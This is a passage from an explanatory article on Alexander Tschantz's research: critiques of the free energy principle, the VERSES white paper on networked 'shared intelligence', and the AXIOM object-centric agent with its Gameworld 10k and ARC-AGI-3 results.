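These papers tested predictive coding only in simulation. For his thesis, Tschantz also used active inference to model human behaviour. He reports in the abstract that an active inference model best explained people's information-seeking in an eye-tracking study. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants, the task or the other models he tested. The other models matter because outperforming a model of random eye movements would be much weaker evidence than outperforming another model of information-seeking.

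His 2022 simulations of bodily regulation covered three kinds of control. Roughly, homeostatic control corrects a disturbance, allostatic control acts before one happens, and goal-directed control pursues a longer plan.

### Whether the principle can be tested

An eye-tracking study can refute a particular model of information-seeking but not the free energy principle itself, which Tschantz places in "the unfalsifiable territory of mathematical equivalences and tautological constructions". The principle's scientific value would then lie in the specific models that people build from it.

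The speed of human vision is evidence against a version of predictive coding that relies only on slow iteration, and the hybrid model is a response to that evidence. Both versions minimise variational free energy, so the free energy principle is compatible with either. A model's failure therefore doesn't refute the principle, but its success is also rather weak support for it.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021), which Tschantz co-wrote, examined whether the principle could be mathematically correct and still not apply to living things. This question was broader than his dispute over expected free energy, which concerned only how agents plan. The paper checked the principle's conditions in weakly coupled linear systems with random noise, where each variable changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of the variables plus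 noise, and the weights between different variables are small. The researchers could work out the behaviour of these systems precisely, and they thought that a principle that failed here was unlikely to hold in more complicated cases.

The free energy principle divides a system's variables into external, sensory, active and internal states. Internal and external states affect each other only through the sensory and active ones. The principle also requires a Markov blanket, which means that once the sensory and active states are known, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. This wiring does not guarantee a blanket, because influences travel around the loop and build up correlations over time. The researchers found that a blanket exists approximately when the couplings are very weak. In a more precise approximation, most of the systems no longer have one.

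A further condition rules out "solenoidal" flow between the four groups, which is a tendency of the states to circulate, like water around a drain. Such flow occurs in systems that are out of equilibrium, as all living things are. Without it, every influence between groups must be equally strong in both directions. External states have no direct influence on active states, so active states could not directly influence the external world. For the same reason, the senses could not directly affect the internal states. This excludes most of the ways organisms interact with their surroundings.

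In many linear systems, the most likely internal state does correspond to a most likely external state, as the free energy principle predicts. But this happens even in systems with no Markov blanket.

The last problem is that the principle's equations give a system's average motion over all the histories that could have led to the same sensory and active states. Aguilera and colleagues show that this average can differ greatly from what the system does. In one example with two variables, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average motion suggests it is moving away. In the weakly coupled systems, the average matched the actual motion only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it.

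Friston and two colleagues had already proposed a more cautious reading in 2021, in which a system looks as if it performs inference, but only on average. The critics compare this to saying that animals in a population maximise, on average, the number of genes they pass on. Even if that is true, it reveals little about what a particular animal will do next.

The analysis doesn't cover strongly coupled or nonlinear systems, where the critics expect the problems to be worse but leave the question open. It also doesn't refute predictive coding or active inference. They say neither depends entirely on this mathematics, although both draw "intellectual and rhetorical support" from it. The critics cite Tschantz's model of a bacterium as one example of work that appeals to the principle.

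Friston was one of several people who gave the critics comments on their manuscript. Published replies began to appear in spring 2022. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) discusses two of the critics' points and accepts their derivations as largely correct, but denies that they are fatal to the principle. Sakthivadivel concedes that the principle, written in terms of a system's states, is the wrong tool for certain simple systems, but conjectures that a version written in terms of paths (whole trajectories through time) would work much more widely.

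In October 2022, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, including Sakthivadivel, set out a version of this kind. It is relevant to the complaint about averages because a trajectory includes the history that an average over states leaves out. It is less clear whether this version helps with the finding that the principle's conditions exclude one-way influences between an organism and its environment.

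## Research at VERSES: shared intelligence and game-playing agents

In December 2022 Tschantz co-authored *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper that used the free energy principle as the foundation for a plan to build advanced AI, although he had earlier helped to question how widely the principle applies. The paper has 20 authors, including the two founders of VERSES, with Friston listed first and Tschantz fourth. All of them gave VERSES as an affiliation.

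### A network of agents

Friston and colleagues expect AI more capable than people to be a network rather than a single machine. Its members would include humans, software agents, and devices such as sensors and autonomous vehicles. Each would have its own model of the world and exchange beliefs with the others. The white paper calls this "shared intelligence".

The main illustration is a person locked in a large dark room who feels a tail, some legs and a trunk, and eventually works out that there is an elephant inside. Six people can work this out much faster by telling each other what they feel. Suppose the odds against an elephant start at 100 to 1, and each touch multiplies the odds of an elephant by five. One touch raises the probability to about 5%, but six independent touches raise it to over 99%.

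This works only if everyone has the same concept of a trunk and a word for it. If three of the six people are only repeating what the other three said, the correct probability is about 56%, and anyone who counts all six reports as independent evidence will be far too confident.

In the proposed network, a message would therefore give the parameters of a probability distribution, including how uncertain the sender is, and identify the message's subject and origin. The label of origin could help with double counting, though Friston and colleagues don't present it as a remedy for that. Each agent would attend to the messages that promised the most information gain. One complication they mention is that agents with a preference for certain partners can form echo chambers.

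AI systems would need a common language for all this, and Friston and colleagues doubt that unmodified English would work. They point out that AI systems trained to write prompts for language models often produce nonsense strings, which they take as evidence that these models don't use English as people do. They propose a new modelling language in which messages have spatial addresses, and refer to the "Spatial Web" standards that a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was developing.

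The plan has four stages. Friston and colleagues allow six months for "sentient" systems (meaning responsive to the senses, not conscious), which would seek information as well as preferred outcomes. They allow a year for "sophisticated" systems, which would plan by predicting how their actions would change their beliefs, and they equate this stage with artificial general intelligence. They allow two years for "sympathetic" systems, which could take the perspective of their users, and eight for the "shared" intelligence that would emerge from a network of them.

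These dates were far too optimistic. Friston and colleagues considered the first two stages already established in theory and in small demonstrations, so the timeframes were presumably for wider deployment. Even counting from the revised version of January 2024, the first three timeframes have passed. In May 2025 VERSES reported on an agent that could learn simple arcade games.

### Scaling and human values

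In the white paper, Friston and colleagues are sceptical of trying to reach general intelligence merely by adding data, parameters and layers to a model. They argue that natural intelligence grows by combining smaller intelligences. A school of fish, for example, can follow a gradient of light even though each fish senses only the brightness where it is. The researchers add that minimising free energy penalises needless complexity, so an agent should be able to learn from a small amount of well-chosen data.

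The examples from nature show that collective intelligence is common, but they don't show that engineers have to build AI the same way. Friston and colleagues also concede that probabilistic models have severe computational difficulties of their own, although they expect approximations such as variational free energy to make these manageable.

Friston and colleagues treat the alignment of AI with human values as largely a matter of mutual understanding. An agent that shared parts of its generative model with people could see things from their point of view, and people could inspect its explicit beliefs more easily than the workings of a neural network. A network of people and such agents would also have to protect individuality, because each person knows something that nobody else does. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the network could go wrong, for instance by eliminating differences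 of opinion or by settling into something like the relationship between predators and prey. They expect that preventing biased or harmful uses of AI will require regulation and new ethical norms as well as technical measures.

One problem with this approach is that an agent can understand people without caring about them, as a fraudster may understand a victim. Friston and colleagues offer a partial answer. An active inference agent's preferences are part of its generative model, and they say that agents with shared models come to have shared goals. But the people in the dark room share only beliefs about an elephant. The white paper doesn't explain how to ensure that an AI system also adopts human preferences, or whose it should adopt when people disagree.

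No particular claim in the white paper can safely be attributed to Tschantz. For example, the paper derives curiosity from the minimisation of free energy, the argument that he, Millidge and Buckley had rebutted in 2020, yet all three signed it. There is no known talk or interview in which Tschantz gives his own views on AI risk or alignment.

### How AXIOM works

His other work at VERSES was more technical. *From pixels to planning* (2024), led by Friston, introduced a quick way to build a layered model from data by adding parts as needed. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), also led by Friston, concerns how an agent can choose the observations that best distinguish between rival models of the world. A 2025 patent covers a way to specify agents in natural language.

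The most ambitious agent from this period was AXIOM. Researchers had usually designed an active inference agent's model by hand for a single task. Deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks, can learn many tasks but need a lot of data. AXIOM was designed to combine the advantages of both. It has a few general assumptions about objects built in and learns the rest. The paper lists Tschantz, Heins and Toon Van de Maele as contact authors but doesn't specify who did which part.

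AXIOM consists of four mixture models instead of neural networks. Each one models data by sorting them into clusters. One game it plays is Bounce, a version of Pong in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball past an opponent.

The first model finds the objects. It represents each pixel with five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and treats the pixels as coming from a small number of coloured blobs. In Bounce, these would be the ball and the two paddles. AXIOM describes each object with ten numbers, including its position, velocity, colour and size.

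The second model sorts objects into types by colour and shape. AXIOM then applies what it learns about one object to every object of the same type, which saves a lot of time in a game with many identical cars.

The third is a library of simple motions. Each motion is a linear rule,

x_t = D x_{t−1} + b

where x is the object's state and D and b are fixed numbers. If the ball is at 10 and moves 2 units per frame, the rule for free flight puts it at 12 in the next frame with the same velocity. Another rule could reverse the velocity, as happens when the ball hits a paddle. Each rule is very simple, but an object can follow a complicated path by switching between them.

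The fourth model predicts which rule an object will follow next and whether there will be a reward. It stores situations, each recording an object's type, position and velocity, the nearest other object, the player's action, and what followed. For example, it might record that a ball close to a paddle switches to the reversing rule. To make a prediction, AXIOM finds the stored situations most like the present one.

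All four models start small and grow. For each new piece of data, AXIOM calculates how probable it is under every existing cluster. If the highest probability is below a threshold, AXIOM creates a new cluster. The first time the ball bounces, for instance, the free-flight rule makes a bad prediction, so AXIOM adds a motion to its library. It learns from each frame as it arrives and doesn't need to store old ones for retraining.

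If AXIOM only added situations to its model, it would end up with thousands of them. Every 500 frames, it therefore tries merging pairs of similar ones. It keeps a merger if the simpler model predicts rewards and motions at least as well on data that AXIOM simulates. Suppose AXIOM loses one point when the ball gets past its paddle near the top of the screen, and another when the ball gets past near the bottom. It stores these as two situations, neither of which covers the middle. Merging them could produce one situation that covers the whole edge of the screen, including places where the ball has never got past.

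To plan, AXIOM simulates 512 action sequences of 32 steps each and scores them by expected free energy. It then acts and plans again, much as Tschantz's 2019 control agent did, but AXIOM carries over what it learned about good actions from one step to the next instead of searching for several rounds at each step. The researchers also multiply the information gain by 0.1, a factor that isn't part of the definition of expected free energy.

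### The Gameworld 10k test

The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games they created with the help of a large language model. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps, gaining a point for a success and losing one for a failure. They compared AXIOM with two strong deep reinforcement learning agents, the model-free BBF and Google's DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. The scores below are total rewards, averaged over ten runs.

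| Game | Task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly between pipes | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | Play Pong | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | Cross a busy road | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | Avoid other cars | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | Catch falling bombs | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | Catch fruit, avoid rocks | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
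| Gold | Collect coins, avoid dogs | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | Collect items, avoid obstacles | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | Break bricks with a ball | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | Jump over obstacles | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better of them in two, and scored lower than either in Cross and Drive. The researchers overstate this result when they say it did at least as well in every game. Its lead in Impact is small compared with the variation between runs, but its leads in Gold and Hunt are very large. When the researchers gave the other agents 100,000 steps on these two games, BBF matched AXIOM's 10,000-step performance on Hunt, but DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress there. Both improved on Gold without reaching AXIOM's level.

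Without merging, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

Information gain, on the other hand, lowered AXIOM's score in eight of the ten games. Collisions are informative at first, so an agent that seeks information has a reason to repeat them even though they lower its score. The result for Cross is misleading, because the version without information gain got the best score by no longer trying to cross the road after a few collisions. The researchers expect information gain to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find, which would fit Tschantz's earlier result on the mountain car. Still, the result is disappointing for active inference, since seeking information is the main thing that distinguishes its planning from the pursuit of reward.

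AXIOM had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, while BBF had 6.47 million and DreamerV3 had 420 million. AXIOM took 18 milliseconds to update its model at each step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3.

The total computing time is less clear. The researchers report that AXIOM and BBF each needed about 30 minutes per game on one high-end graphics processor, and DreamerV3 two and a half hours. But they also report that AXIOM took 534 milliseconds to plan each step when it considered 512 sequences, as it did in the main tests. Including the updates, this comes to about 92 minutes for 10,000 steps, so AXIOM may have been only about twice as fast as DreamerV3. VERSES claimed a 39-fold advantage in a press release on Stockwatch, probably in part because AXIOM needed fewer steps to learn.

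### What AXIOM knew in advance

The test favoured AXIOM because the games closely match its assumptions. Every object is a simple shape in a single colour, so fitting coloured blobs to pixels works well. Objects follow smooth paths except when they interact, which suits a library of linear motions. BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn from pixels without any of these assumptions.

VERSES openly explained that it built new games because Atari games, the usual test for such agents, contain quirks that hinder agents with built-in assumptions about objects and physics. Gameworld replaces these quirks with "designed regularities". This is a sensible way to study whether such assumptions speed up learning, and the results strongly suggest that correct ones do, but it is poorly suited to showing how AXIOM would perform when its assumptions are wrong.

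Prior knowledge can improve AXIOM's performance. The researchers gave one variant a fixed distance at which objects interact, tuned for the game, instead of having it learn the distance. This variant scored higher than the standard version in nine of the ten games. The researchers discuss several other agents that divide scenes into objects but didn't test them. Comparing AXIOM with these agents would have helped to separate the value of its assumptions about objects from the value of its way of learning.

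The researchers also tested AXIOM by changing a game's appearance halfway through. It coped well with new shapes, but new colours often lowered its score for a while because it mistook familiar objects for new ones. Since its model is easy to read, the researchers could set it to identify objects by shape alone, which prevented the drop in some games. This made no difference in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape.

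The researchers acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions by hand and leave more complicated games such as Atari and Minecraft to future work. VERSES published a blog post called *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference*, but *AXIOM* reports no Atari results.

Outside reactions to AXIOM were friendly. According to TipRanks, the *WIRED* journalist Will Knight highlighted its "impressive efficiency", and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, commented on the approach's general goals. VERSES (2025) publicised these comments as "industry acclaim" under a heading that called AXIOM a "very original" path to artificial general intelligence, but interest in AXIOM's goals isn't evidence that it will reach them. VERSES also lists as third-party validation a report by Soothsayer Analytics (2025), which describes AXIOM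 as a general-purpose framework but cites only tests on the same ten games.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is an independent test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out the goal and learn how the game behaves. The test also measures how many actions the agent needs, the kind of efficiency AXIOM's designers wanted. In February 2026 VERSES said that it was applying its technology to ARC-AGI-3, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary*. No known source gives a score, and four months later the company announced that it was withdrawing from AI research.

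General-purpose models improved quickly over the same year. When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later completed levels in these games.

It doesn't seem to have done so by trying everything. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person. Such models have already learned from vast amounts of data, so this doesn't show that they could match AXIOM starting from nothing, but it does weaken the argument that an AI system needs a hand-built model of objects to learn a new game efficiently.
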